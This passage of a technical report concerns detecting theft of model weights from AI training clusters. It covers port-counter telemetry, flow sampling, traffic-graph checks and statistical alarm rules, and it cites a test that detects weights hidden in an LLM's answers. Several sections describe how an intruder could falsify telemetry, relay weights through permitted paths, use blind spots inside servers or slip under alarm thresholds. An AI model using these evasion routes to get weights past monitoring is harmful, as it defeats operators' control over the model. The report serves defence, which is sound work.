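| Network | Hourly statistics for the whole cluster differ by more than 20% from those of the previous month |
| Tenant or application | Congestion above 70% in a partition, identified by its partition key |

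The link alerts are for maintenance. If the measurements include traffic volume, a large theft might show up as a link anomaly, but the anomaly would not identify the data or where it went.

The network alert is too coarse to detect theft inside a large training job. The example configuration sends about 119,000 TB an hour. The default threshold is 20%, and 20% of that traffic equals about 29,000 copies of the model. Operators can lower the threshold, but even 1% equals more than 1,400 copies. An ordinary change to the job, such as adding servers, could also easily set off the alert.

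The partition alert measures congestion, which is data waiting at ports to be sent. A thief using a lightly loaded link would cause little or none. The product also shows whether a partition is active at unusual times, which may be useful on a cluster shared by several customers, but a developer that puts a whole training job in one partition would learn little from it.

Operators should also check which alerts their version includes. The analytics chapter of the version 2.14.1 manual, from January 2026, lists only cluster status, link anomaly and link failure prediction. The manual's instructions for programmers still include a chapter on "Suspicious Behavior", so the change may only be in presentation.

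NVIDIA's example of misuse is cryptocurrency mining. Sparks mentions it in *Minimize Supercomputing Data Center Downtime and Increase Security*, which announces the product, and NVIDIA later said a planned integration with other software could detect mining on a life-science system. Mining changes what a machine does for hours or days, whereas copying a model from a fast port can take seconds.

A search in December 2026 found no published test of Cyber-AI, or of any other detector based on port counters, against theft of model weights. Published tests of weight-theft detection examine a model's answers instead. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed prompts on a trusted server to find weights hidden in the choice of words, and tested this on four models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* addresses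 the same form of theft and treats fast bulk transfers as the easier case. The numbers for an almost idle exit support that view, but nobody has shown how often an alarm inside a working fabric would be correct.

### When the measurements are false

An intruder who can change the telemetry doesn't need to hide the transfer. Software flaws could give an intruder control of some of the systems that telemetry passes through. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in UFM's web interface that could let a logged-in user run code and gain higher privileges. NVD's *CVE-2024-0130 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, lists data tampering among the possible results of an earlier flaw in UFM and Cyber-AI. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced fixes in February for two of its switch operating systems, Cumulus Linux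 and NVOS. These notices don't show that anyone used the flaws for theft, but they are a reason not to trust a fabric manager or switch automatically.

Centralised collection increases the damage from one break-in. According to a newer edition of NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, since version 6.25.1 a single background service by default collects UFM's primary telemetry, calculates rates and checks thresholds. An intruder who controls that service could lower a port's total before the threshold check, so that no unusual number appears on the dashboard. When several UFM machines share the collection, the manual's examples use unencrypted HTTP to send readings between them, so someone on that network might be able to alter the readings in transit.

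InfiniBand offers some protection through a performance-management key, which restricts who can read the counters and, optionally, who can reset them. NVIDIA describes such keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. They can stop an unauthorised machine from sending a reset command, but they don't prove that a device's reply is true. NVIDIA also warns that a compromised server adapter can give a false identity or present itself as a switch. The remedy is to have the fabric's management software check the devices it finds against a fixed file that lists which device belongs on each port.

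The defender can make false readings harder to sustain by collecting from points that don't share administrators or software.

| What the intruder controls | What the intruder can falsify | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Readings from its own network cards | The switch port at the other end of the cable |
| One switch | The totals for its own ports | Neighbouring switches and servers |
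| The fabric manager | Any reading that it gathers or stores | A separate collector that queries the switches directly |
| The fabric manager and many switches | A consistent set of false totals | A device at the exit that other staff run |

A large transfer is hard to hide by falsifying the counters on only one switch. If the switch subtracts 1 TB from both its received and sent totals, the two still balance, but they no longer match its neighbours' totals. On a fabric with four planes, a false total in one plane would also differ from the totals in the other three, because the network cards spread traffic evenly among the planes.

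Switch counters can also be compared with measurements from inside the servers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) samples nine GPU counters once a second, including data sent and received over the server's internal bus, without measurably slowing the work. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* tracks each network card's traffic over microseconds, but its alarm is triggered by a fall in bandwidth, so the defender would need to write a different rule to detect theft. An intruder with administrator rights could falsify either set of readings, but would have to keep them consistent with the counters on a switch that the server doesn't control.

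An operator who can set up independent collection at only a few places should start with the exit ports. A switch and a separately managed router on the same exit cable can each send traffic totals to a different collector, and the readings take up very little data. An intruder would then have to compromise both devices, or both collectors, to hide the transfer.

Missing readings also need investigation. If telemetry stops for ten minutes and the counter keeps running, the next reading includes everything that passed during the gap. If the counter was reset during the gap, the defender can only calculate an upper limit from the link speed. That limit is 30 TB for a 400 Gb/s port and 75 GB for a 1 Gb/s management port.

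## Using mirrored and sampled flows to see who talks to whom

A port counter shows how much data a server sent, but not where it went. Each packet's header contains the destination. On an Ethernet fabric, switches can copy or sample packets for a separate collector, and the defender can use these packets to build a graph with an edge between any two machines that exchange data. A training job needs few of the possible edges, so an edge to a machine outside the job can reveal a theft too small to noticeably change any port's total.

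### Copying packets from a switch

Huawei's *Intelligent Traffic Analysis for RoCEv2 Flows* describes a RoCE packet as starting with an Ethernet header, then an IP header with the source and destination addresses, then a UDP header with port number 4791. A fourth header, inherited from InfiniBand, gives the type of operation, the destination's queue pair and a sequence number. Over IPv4, these headers take up 54 bytes, and the data follows.

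With port mirroring, a switch copies one port's packets to an analyzer port connected to a recording machine. ERSPAN (Encapsulated Remote SPAN) wraps each copy in a new IP packet so it can cross the network to a distant collector. Extreme Networks' *Encapsulated Remote SPAN (ERSPAN)* describes how ports on several switches can send mirrored packets to one destination this way.

Full copies of a training server's packets can include the weights. The collector therefore has to be inside the boundary and as well protected as the checkpoint store. An intruder who can configure a switch could also use mirroring to send weights elsewhere, so the defender should regularly compare every switch's mirroring settings with an approved list.

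The graph needs only packet headers. According to NVIDIA's *Port Mirroring*, a switch can truncate each mirrored packet to 64 bytes, including a 4-byte checksum, which leaves room for all four RoCE headers. IP Infusion's *Traffic Mirroring using ERSPAN* describes a similar option. The length of an RDMA write comes just after these headers and is cut off, so the collector has to estimate volume by counting packets.

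Mirroring capacity is also limited. NVIDIA's first Spectrum switches support three analyzer ports. If copies arrive faster than an analyzer port can send them, the switch drops the excess by default. An operator can turn off this dropping, but the switch may then run out of buffer space and lose training packets. The default is better for a training cluster, though it loses evidence when the fabric is busiest.

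Filters make full mirroring more practical. The defender can set rules on a switch so that it skips traffic between a job's own servers and copies everything else, which should be very little in normal operation. Switches hold a limited number of rules, so this works best if each job's servers have addresses in one block that a single rule can cover.

### Sampling packets

sFlow is a protocol by which a switch sends the collector a random sample of packet headers along with its port counters. NVIDIA specifies that every packet must have the same chance of selection, whichever flow it belongs to. The collector can then estimate a flow's total by multiplying the number of samples by the sampling ratio.

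Suppose a thief sends 1 TB in packets that each carry 4,096 bytes of data, and the switch samples one packet in 10,000:

**10¹² ÷ 4,096 ≈ 244 million packets, and 244 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ 24,400 samples**

NVIDIA's *Monitoring System Statistics and Network Traffic with sFlow* lists a much sparser default rate for a 400 Gb/s port, one packet in 400,000, which would yield about 610 samples. Sampling is also off until an operator enables it.

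At a fixed sampling ratio, the expected number of samples depends on how many packets the thief sends, not how fast. A terabyte sent over a month yields as many samples as one sent in a minute, as long as the collector keeps its records for a month.

One sampled packet is enough to reveal traffic to a machine that should receive nothing from the job. If a switch samples one packet in N, the chance that it samples none of n packets is about e^(−n/N). At one in 10,000, a 123 MB transfer has a 95% chance of being sampled at least once. At NVIDIA's default sampling rate, a transfer has to reach 4.9 GB to have the same chance.

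Sampling is much worse at detecting extra data between machines that already communicate. In the 405-billion-parameter case, a GPU's port sends 605 GB in five minutes, which yields about 14,800 samples at a rate of one packet in 10,000. That number typically varies by about 120 samples by chance, equivalent to 5 GB. The theft of the GPU's own 6.3 GB of weights would therefore be hard to distinguish from random variation, although the port counter would include every byte. The defender should use counters to measure volume and samples to identify which machines communicate.

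Cumulus Linux switches send at most 16,384 samples a second. A 400 Gb/s port at full speed carries about 12 million of these packets a second, so sampling one packet in 10,000 on 64 such ports would produce about 77,000 samples a second. Sampling one in 50,000 would stay within the limit. The average traffic of the 405-billion-parameter job would stay within it even at one in 10,000, but collectives come in bursts, during which the switch would drop samples.

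These switches sample packets only as they enter a port. Sampling at the ports where servers connect to the fabric is enough to record what each server sends before packet spraying spreads it over many paths. The collector should not add samples from switches further along, because it would count the same traffic more than once.

### Flow records for RDMA

A flow record gives the source, destination, start time, duration and size of one transfer. IPFIX is the standard format for exporting these records from network devices. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Export of RoCEv2 BTH Using IPFIX* that IPFIX lacks fields for RDMA details, so a RoCE transfer looks like any other UDP flow. Their draft standard would add fields for the operation type, partition key, queue pairs and sequence number. The February version of the draft was due to expire at the end of August 2026.

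Some products already provide part of this. In April 2026, Arista announced RoCE-aware flow records that its switches build from sampled packets. Phaal (2018) announced that the sFlow-RT collector could decode the InfiniBand headers in RoCE packets, and gave a query that totals bytes by source and destination address. The query counts only traffic to port 4791. A security version should drop that condition because a thief can use ordinary TCP.

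Records built from connection set-ups are less reliable. Huawei's switches create an entry when they detect the packets that open an RDMA connection, so they miss any connection opened before the operator turned the feature on. They also miss connections whose details the two machines exchanged over TCP, as many RDMA applications do, except for those of one Huawei storage product. The feature normally requires traffic in both directions to follow the same path, which packet spraying doesn't guarantee.

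The table compares how much data each method would collect. The last column is based on the 405-billion-parameter job's average gradient traffic, counted once as it leaves each server, and excludes any headers added to carry the copies.

| What the collector receives | From one 400 Gb/s port at full speed | From the whole job in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every packet in full | 400 Gb/s | 2.9 million TB |
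| The first 64 bytes of every packet | 6 Gb/s | 45,000 TB |
| 128 bytes from one packet in 10,000 | 1.2 Mb/s | 9 TB |
| 128 bytes from one packet in 400,000 | 0.03 Mb/s | 0.2 TB |

Recording every header therefore takes too many resources to do across a whole training fabric, but it may be practical at the exits, where there is far less traffic. Sampling takes few enough resources to run everywhere all the time.

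### What InfiniBand offers instead

On InfiniBand, the defender can't mirror packets at the switch. NVIDIA's support staff told a forum user that the InfiniBand specification rules it out (pbayyareddy, *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*).

InfiniBand partitions can prevent unwanted traffic between machines instead of detecting it. According to NVIDIA, the fabric's central management software assigns every machine to its partitions, and an application can't choose another. Within a partition, full members can exchange packets with every member, but limited members only with full members. If training servers and machines with outside connections share no partition, the hardware blocks any direct transfer between them.

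NVIDIA introduced ready-made security profiles for InfiniBand in June 2026. The two profiles for clouds that serve several customers include partition isolation, but the General profile for single-tenant clusters has only a basic configuration. A developer with its own cluster would naturally pick General and then have to set up partitions separately. A new verification tool checks the fabric's settings and logs but doesn't inspect traffic.

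The defender has to collect data on the servers to see who talks to whom on InfiniBand. NVIDIA's ibdump captures packets at a server's network card. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) records individual RDMA operations on InfiniBand or RoCE and tabulates how much each GPU or server sent to every other.

*SigmaTrace* also covers GPU-initiated networking, a newer kind of transfer that most host tools miss. A program on the GPU prepares the request and then writes to a "doorbell", a register that signals the network card to start. The CPU takes no part, so host tools have no library call to record. *SigmaTrace* substitutes ordinary memory for the doorbell, records each write and passes it on to the card. Host-side recording slowed all-reduce by 1.3% on 128 GPUs.

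However, it is a performance profiler and assembles its results only after the program ends. It also loads into the program it measures, so an intruder could run another program without it. On InfiniBand, partitions and switch counters are therefore stronger evidence than a graph made on the hosts.

### Reconstructing a job from its flows

LLMPrism, a system described in May 2025, shows how much flow records can reveal about a job. It diagnoses slow training jobs at Huawei Cloud, where the operator runs the network but can't look inside its customers' software. The system has been in use on a production platform since October 2024. It works in three steps:

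1. **Find the jobs.** Every GPU starts in its own group. Whenever a flow connects two GPUs, the system merges their groups, a method known as union-find. GPUs in the same final group have exchanged data directly or through a chain of others.
2. **Identify the parallelism.** The system distinguishes pipeline pairs from data-parallel pairs by the sizes of their flows. A pipeline pair keeps sending activations of the same size, whereas a data-parallel pair sends gradients in pieces of several sizes.
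3. **Find the training steps.** Data-parallel traffic recurs at every step. A change-point algorithm, which looks for moments when the pattern of a series shifts, uses its timing to mark where one step ends and the next begins.

In the 405-billion-parameter configuration, the first step would produce eight groups of 2,048 GPUs instead of a single group, because the tensor traffic between the eight groups stays inside the servers. An operator can merge the groups because all eight occupy the same 2,048 servers.

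LLMPrism used one minute of flows to correctly identify the jobs and how each one divided its work. Its reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or about 18 milliseconds in a six-second step. Operators use these timelines to find the cause of slow training.

A defender could use the same reconstruction to check the job's official configuration file. If the file lists 128 data-parallel copies but the flows show 64, either the file is wrong or someone has changed it. The flows come from the network, so an intruder would have to falsify more than the file to make the two match.

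### Turning the graph into a security check

Such a graph might also help detect weight theft, because a transfer to a machine outside the job adds an edge that the job doesn't need. This is an inference from the use of these graphs in performance diagnosis, and a search in December 2026 found no published test of it.

LLMPrism's first step would hide that edge if the defender copied it unchanged. Union-find merges any two groups that exchange data, so it would treat the thief's machine as another member of the job. A security check should instead start with the scheduler's list of members, work out the permitted edges from the parallelism configuration, and add connections to storage and any transfers in the register of authorised copies. It should then compare the observed edges with this list.

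In the 405-billion-parameter case, the list would contain at most 1.06 million pairs of GPUs, so checking a flow against it takes very little computation.

Training jobs send small coordination messages, so a few packets between machines in the same job that don't normally communicate are little cause for suspicion, but several gigabytes need an explanation. The defender can be much stricter about traffic with machines outside the job, once the permitted list includes the monitoring and management services that training servers contact.

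The defender should identify the sender by the switch port where its packets entered the fabric. An intruder who controls a server may be able to forge the source address in its packets, but can't change which cable they arrive on. Samples usually include the port, and the cluster's cabling records show which server it connects to.

### Other systems that use the structure of the traffic

Diagnosis systems have had considerable success using the regularity of training traffic to find network failures. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) infers the small set of network paths that a job uses repeatedly and looks for failures there. Over six months in production, it found 4,816 network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall, and located the faulty component in 95.7% of cases.

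*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) compares each switch's traffic from one repetition of a collective to the next. Each switch can make this comparison alone, without sending test packets. In preliminary tests on a fabric with 32 first-layer switches, the method found a single link that was corrupting 1.5% of its packets during a ring all-reduce. A steady theft that began before the comparison and continued throughout might look like part of the regular pattern, so the defender would still need an independent prediction of the traffic.

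*Mycroft* (2025) diagnoses failures and slowdowns by tracing how the parts of a collective depend on one another, and *Vedrfolnir* (2026) diagnoses slow collectives on RoCE networks.

Their accuracy doesn't carry over to theft. These systems mostly look for legitimate traffic that is late, missing or damaged, but a thief adds traffic and has a reason to leave the job's own transfers undisturbed. Liu and colleagues measured precision against thousands of real failures, but a defender has no comparable set of real thefts and would have to stage transfers to measure a detection rate.

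### What encryption changes

RoCE has no built-in encryption, so anyone who can copy packets from the fabric can read the data as well as the headers. Heer and colleagues used this lack of encryption to inspect data in the network card. Their small neural network flagged 97.83% of packets that contained only malicious programs, and 89.35% of those programs when they were embedded in larger messages. The harmless examples in its training data were tables, images and text, which differ greatly from compiled programs.

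Inside the fabric, stolen weights can be the same bytes as legitimate traffic, so content inspection can't reliably tell them apart. It may be more useful at an exit, where weights should never appear. A thief can still encrypt or compress the weights first to make them look like random data, but unexplained random-looking data would be worth investigating on a link that should carry readable logs.

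The operator may also encrypt traffic on the fabric in case someone taps its cables. In Heer and colleagues' tests, a 16-core processor could encrypt only about 3.6 GB/s of a 12.5 GB/s link, while encryption in their network card kept up with the link and added 25 nanoseconds of delay. If the card encrypts only the data, switches can still read the addresses and count the packets, so the graph check still works.

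The outer header of an encrypted tunnel shows only the two devices at the ends, so many servers behind one device look like a single machine. To tell the servers apart, the defender has to sample traffic before it enters the tunnel or get flow records from the device that encrypts it.

### Transfers that the graph misses

The graph leaves out traffic inside a server, which Avesani and colleagues note is hard to inspect without special hardware. An intruder can therefore gather weights from all eight GPUs in a server unobserved. In the 405-billion-parameter configuration, those GPUs hold only one-sixteenth of the model, or about 51 GB, so the intruder has to get the rest over the fabric or from storage. The blind spot is larger in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, where NVLink connects 72 GPUs with enough combined memory for several copies of a trillion-parameter model.

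An intruder can also relay weights between the job's own servers. Servers that hold neighbouring pipeline stages already exchange data, so the intruder can pass the model along that chain to one server without adding an edge to the traffic graph. Only the last transfer, to a machine outside the job, adds an edge.

Storage can hide even that transfer, because training servers legitimately write to it. Weights can go from a member of the job to storage, and then through an authorised gateway, using only permitted edges. The defender then depends on byte counts, timing and the register. The graph should cover the storage and management networks as well as the compute fabric, and the inventory should link each server's addresses on all of them. Otherwise, a server that receives weights on one network and sends them out on another looks like two unrelated machines.

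Changes in job membership cause false edges. A replacement server looks like an outsider until the scheduler updates its list. If the defender combines an hour of flows into one graph, a server that moved from one job to another appears to connect them. Edges and membership records therefore need timestamps. When an edge doesn't match the membership records, the monitor can wait briefly for an updated list, but it should save the flow records meanwhile, because a theft could finish before the list arrives.

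## Deciding when a deviation should raise an alarm

The defender can now calculate the residual (observed traffic minus predicted traffic) for every port and sampling interval. Even without theft, the residual is rarely exactly zero, because of retransmitted packets, mistimed readings and late register entries. The defender therefore needs a rule for how large a residual, or how long a run of small ones, justifies an investigation.

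### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that false alarms limit a detector more than missed intrusions do. The example is a small site that writes 1 million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so an intruder accounts for only 20 records in a million. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm (A) comes from an intrusion (I):

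**P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]**

If 20 records in a million are malicious, a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 produces alarms that are genuine about two-thirds of the time. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of the malicious records reduces the share of genuine alarms from about 67% to 58%.

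A defender who samples 20,000 ports in a training cluster every 30 seconds and tests each reading runs 57.6 million tests a day. A false alarm rate of one in a million would then produce about 58 false alarms a day, or 21,000 a year. With one attempted theft a year, only about one investigation in 21,000 would find anything. Axelsson expected a security officer in this position to start ignoring the alarms, and an intruder could speed that up by provoking false ones.

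Cutting this to one false alarm a year requires an error rate of about one in 21 billion readings. If residuals followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 4.75 to about 6.5 standard deviations would be enough. But real traffic has more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and nobody can check the threshold in advance because the whole cluster would take a year to produce enough readings to contain one event that rare.

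False alarms also arrive in groups. A late update from the scheduler can push thousands of ports over the threshold in the same half-minute, so software should combine alarms by job before anyone sees them.

The defender does better to test fewer things, or to collect evidence over many samples before raising an alarm, than to raise the threshold. The first option favours monitoring the exits, where there are few links and little traffic.

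### What a single-sample threshold misses

The simplest rule raises an alarm when one reading exceeds a fixed limit. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace this rule to Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s. They note that it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier readings.

Suppose the residual at an exit averages zero in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 20 Mb/s between five-minute samples. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 105,120 samples, the alarm threshold is about 86 Mb/s, assuming the samples are independent and normally distributed. A thief who sends out a steady extra 5 Mb/s raises the chance of crossing that threshold from about 1 in 105,000 to 1 in 35,000 per sample. On average, the alarm comes after 122 days, by which time the thief has taken 6.6 TB.

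The rule works well against fast transfers. An extra 100 Mb/s would usually cross the threshold in the first or second sample.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the residuals and so notices an excess that persists. After each sample, the defender updates a running total S:

**S = max(0, previous S + residual − allowance)**

Subtracting the allowance from each residual makes the running total drift downwards in normal operation, and the total resets to zero whenever it would go negative. With an allowance of 2.5 Mb/s, residuals of 10, −15, 30 and 5 Mb/s give totals of 7.5, 0, 27.5 and 30. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

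Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the rule from likelihood ratios. For each possible start time, the rule compares how well "theft began then" and "no theft" explain the readings since, and it keeps the start time that most favours theft. The defender only has to store a single running total, not the old readings. If the distributions before and after the change are known exactly, no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

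To set the threshold, the defender needs the average run length (ARL), the average number of samples before an alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by Siegmund, which takes these forms when the allowance is half the excess to be detected:

**ARL without theft = (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ 2k²**

**ARL with theft = (e^(−2kb) + 2kb − 1) ÷ 2k²**

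Here k is the allowance and b is the threshold plus 1.166, all in standard deviations. For the exit, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The excess is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 standard deviations, so k is 0.125 and 2k² is 0.03125.
2. One false alarm a year means an ARL without theft of 105,120. Solving the first formula gives 2kb ≈ 8.10, so b ≈ 32.4 and the threshold is about 31.2 standard deviations, or 625 Mb/s.
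3. The second formula gives (8.10 − 1) ÷ 0.03125 ≈ 227 samples, which is 19 hours.
4. At 5 Mb/s, about 43 GB has left by then.

The 43 GB is about 4% of a 1 TB model, but enough for a complete copy of a 21-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter. The delay is an average, and individual thefts would typically be detected about 100 samples earlier or later. It assumes that the total is at zero when the theft begins, which is when detection is slowest.

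The formula adds 1.166 because the total, which is updated every five minutes, jumps past its limits instead of touching them. This correction is twice the 0.583 that *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) gives for the same effect. Without it, the formula would predict a false alarm about every nine months at this threshold.

Halme and Koivunen give a cruder bound that provides another check. With the threshold measured in units of log-likelihood, the ARL without theft is at least e raised to that threshold. Using this bound, the defender needs a threshold of 11.6, compared with 7.8 in the calculation above. By Siegmund's formula, detection would then take about 347 samples and 65 GB would leave. However, the guaranteed ARL wouldn't depend on the approximation, although it would still depend on the assumed distribution.

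The permitted number of false alarms affects the delay less than one might expect.

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 5 Mb/s theft | Data lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.3 hours | 10 GB |
| 30 days | 12 hours | 28 GB |
| 1 year | 19 hours | 43 GB |
| 10 years | 25 hours | 56 GB |

Better prediction has a larger effect. If a more accurate register halved the standard deviation to 10 Mb/s, detection would take 68 samples at one false alarm a year, and 13 GB would leave before the alarm instead of 43 GB.

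CUSUM detects fast transfers more slowly than the single-sample rule. With these settings, it would take about seven samples to detect an extra 100 Mb/s, so the defender should run both rules and divide the permitted false alarms between them. Because the defender won't know the thief's transfer rate in advance, another option is to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different size of change, as Wang and Xie describe.

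### Correlated traffic

The calculation treats successive traffic samples as independent, but at a real exit they seldom are. A software update or a busy afternoon can raise the residual for an hour at a time, and the total then climbs much as it would during a theft.

Tang and MacNeill (1993) show in *The Effect of Serial Correlation on Tests for Parameter Change* that positive correlation between successive samples increases false alarms in tests for a change, and they give a correction factor. If the correlation between adjacent samples is φ, and it is multiplied by φ at each further step, the factor is (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ). Sums over long periods then vary as if the samples were independent and each had a variance that many times larger.

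The next table applies this factor to the exit. The second column uses the original threshold, and the other two use a threshold that was reset to allow one false alarm a year.

| Correlation between neighbouring samples | False alarms at the original threshold | Average delay after resetting it | Data lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One a year | 19 hours | 43 GB |
| 0.5 | One about every 4 days | 2 days | 108 GB |
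| 0.9 | Several a day | 9 days | 478 GB |

These are approximations, especially the last row, but even moderate correlation makes the 19-hour figure too optimistic by more than a factor of two.

A common remedy is to subtract from each sample the part that the previous one predicts. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that this turns the simple correlated case back into the independent one, so the formulas apply again. But it doesn't recover the lost time. At a correlation of 0.5, subtracting half of the previous sample removes half of the signal from a steady theft but only 13% of the noise. Finding the causes of the correlation helps more. If nightly log uploads raise the residual for an hour, adding them to the register removes both the excess and the correlation.

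### Watching many links at once

A false-alarm rate that suits one link becomes unmanageable across a cluster. If each of 20,000 ports had its own CUSUM with one false alarm a year, the operator would get about 55 a day. Limiting the whole cluster to one false alarm a year would allow each port only one every 20,000 years. This would raise the average detection delay from 227 samples to about 544, assuming the same ratio of excess to noise as at the exit. The longer delay is tolerable in theory, but the calculation again depends on events too rare for anyone to have observed.

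Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any rule with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, whatever its threshold. If there has been no theft and the defender stops to look then, every flagged port is a false finding. They propose limiting errors in proportion to the expected monitoring time instead. An operator who plans to watch for B samples and will accept an error level of q sets the rate at q ÷ B.

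Their method also lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence together, which would help against a thief who spreads a copy over many ports. Detectors that pool all the streams can raise an alarm even sooner, but they don't identify the ports involved. In a suspected theft, a prompt alarm for the whole job may be more useful than a complete list of ports, because investigators can look for the ports afterwards.

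### Tests that stay valid at any time

An average run length (ARL) of one year means that the average time to a false alarm is one year, and there is roughly a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. An e-process limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the idea as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each sample, bets that the traffic is not legitimate, at odds that would be fair or worse if it were. If the traffic is legitimate, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds the starting amount. A large fortune is therefore evidence against that assumption. If each bet multiplies the wealth by a factor E, then

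**wealth M = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ, and the alarm sounds when M ≥ 1/α**

Ville's inequality implies that the probability of legitimate traffic ever setting off the alarm is at most α. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100. The defender can check after every sample and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test.

At the exit, the best bet for detecting a 5 Mb/s excess multiplies the wealth at each sample by e^(0.25z − 0.03125), where z is the residual in standard deviations. If the theft and the test start together, the wealth reaches 100 after about 150 samples. But if the theft starts after 30 clean days, the wealth will have fallen almost to zero and will take roughly another month to recover.

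Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every sample and combining them. The defender loses the lifetime bound but gets a guaranteed ARL, as with CUSUM. Its advantage over CUSUM is that it can work without assuming the readings follow a bell curve, for instance when the defender knows only that they lie between zero and the link's maximum speed.

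Giving each new e-process a smaller starting stake, so that the stakes never total more than one unit, restores the lifetime bound. However, detection then becomes slower the later a theft begins. With one reasonable choice of stakes, the exit detector would need about 890 samples, or three days, to detect a theft that starts after a year, and 166 GB would leave in that time. An operator whose staff can handle one false alarm a year is better off with CUSUM, which detects the theft in 19 hours. The lifetime bound makes more sense where an alarm automatically triggers something expensive, such as stopping a training run.

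### An e-process tested on weight theft

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues published the closest test so far, of their detector that replays prompts on a trusted server. Small numerical differences make some words differ from the replay even on an honest server, so a single mismatch proves little. The detector works as follows:

1. It checks each response for seven events. Each event is a mismatch that meets a certain standard, and the stricter the standard, the less easily numerical noise explains it.
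2. On 125 harmless responses, it measures how often each event occurs and calculates a cautious upper bound, q, for the true rate.
3. After each new response, it multiplies the evidence for each event by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier responses and is zero unless the event has been more frequent than q.
4. It averages the seven results and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

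If q is 10%, for example, the largest permitted bet multiplies the evidence by 5.5 when the event occurs and halves it when it doesn't. The threshold of 200 allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the calibration has a 0.5% chance of setting some bound too low, so the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The paper tested four models in two settings. In the easier one for the defender, the attacker doesn't know the random seed that the trusted server uses for its replay. In the harder one, the attacker knows the seed and can choose deviations that look like numerical noise. The last three columns of the table give the share of attacks detected within 250 responses.

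| Model | Easier setting: median responses to alarm | Harder, lowest data rate | Harder, middle rate | Harder, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detector caught every attack in the easier setting and raised no alarm on harmless traffic. In the harder setting, it missed nearly all attacks at the lowest rate, and it almost never caught an attack on the two mixture-of-experts models, which produced more mismatches in normal operation. The test streams were random re-orderings of 250 responses per setting, so the absence of false alarms adds little to the mathematical proof of the bound. Each attack also started at the first response, whereas a real one might start after months of clean traffic.

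For comparison, the paper applied the word-by-word classifier from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and raised an alarm at the first word labelled dangerous. This rule gave a false alarm on at least 98% of harmless streams. The comparison isn't a fair test of the earlier paper, which left open how to combine the labels, but it does illustrate the base-rate problem, because one mislabelled word among the hundreds in a harmless response is enough to trigger an alarm.

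### What would have to hold on a cluster

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested inference outputs, not traffic between machines in a cluster. An equivalent test for an exit might record which of several fixed limits, such as 20, 40 and 80 Mb/s, each five-minute residual exceeds, and bet on those events. The 1% bound would carry over only under certain conditions.

The calibration period has to be free of theft. The detector measures departures from that period, so a theft already under way would count as normal.

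The guarantee also requires legitimate traffic to stay as it was during calibration. The original detector needs the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts, but a large training job restarts often and has planned configuration changes. Residuals should change less than raw traffic because the prediction adjusts to what the job is doing, but a new software version or an outage followed by a backlog of uploads could still break the guarantee. The defender would have to recalibrate after each major change, using traffic they have reason to trust.

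Correlation is a problem here too. The calibration assumes independent observations, and its bound must hold for the next observation whatever came before. Neighbouring traffic samples violate this assumption if one busy interval makes another more likely. Longer intervals reduce the correlation but leave fewer observations. With 125 observations, the upper bound on an event's probability is 5.6% even if the event never occurred during calibration. A month of five-minute samples would reduce the bound to about 0.08%, but only if the samples were independent.

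The intruder must also be unable to alter the readings. The original design uses a trusted server for this, and a cluster would need counters on a switch that the intruder doesn't control. Even then, predicting traffic is less reliable than replaying a prompt, which shows almost exactly what the server should have produced. A traffic prediction can be wrong for reasons that nobody has thought of.

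### Learned detectors and the missing data

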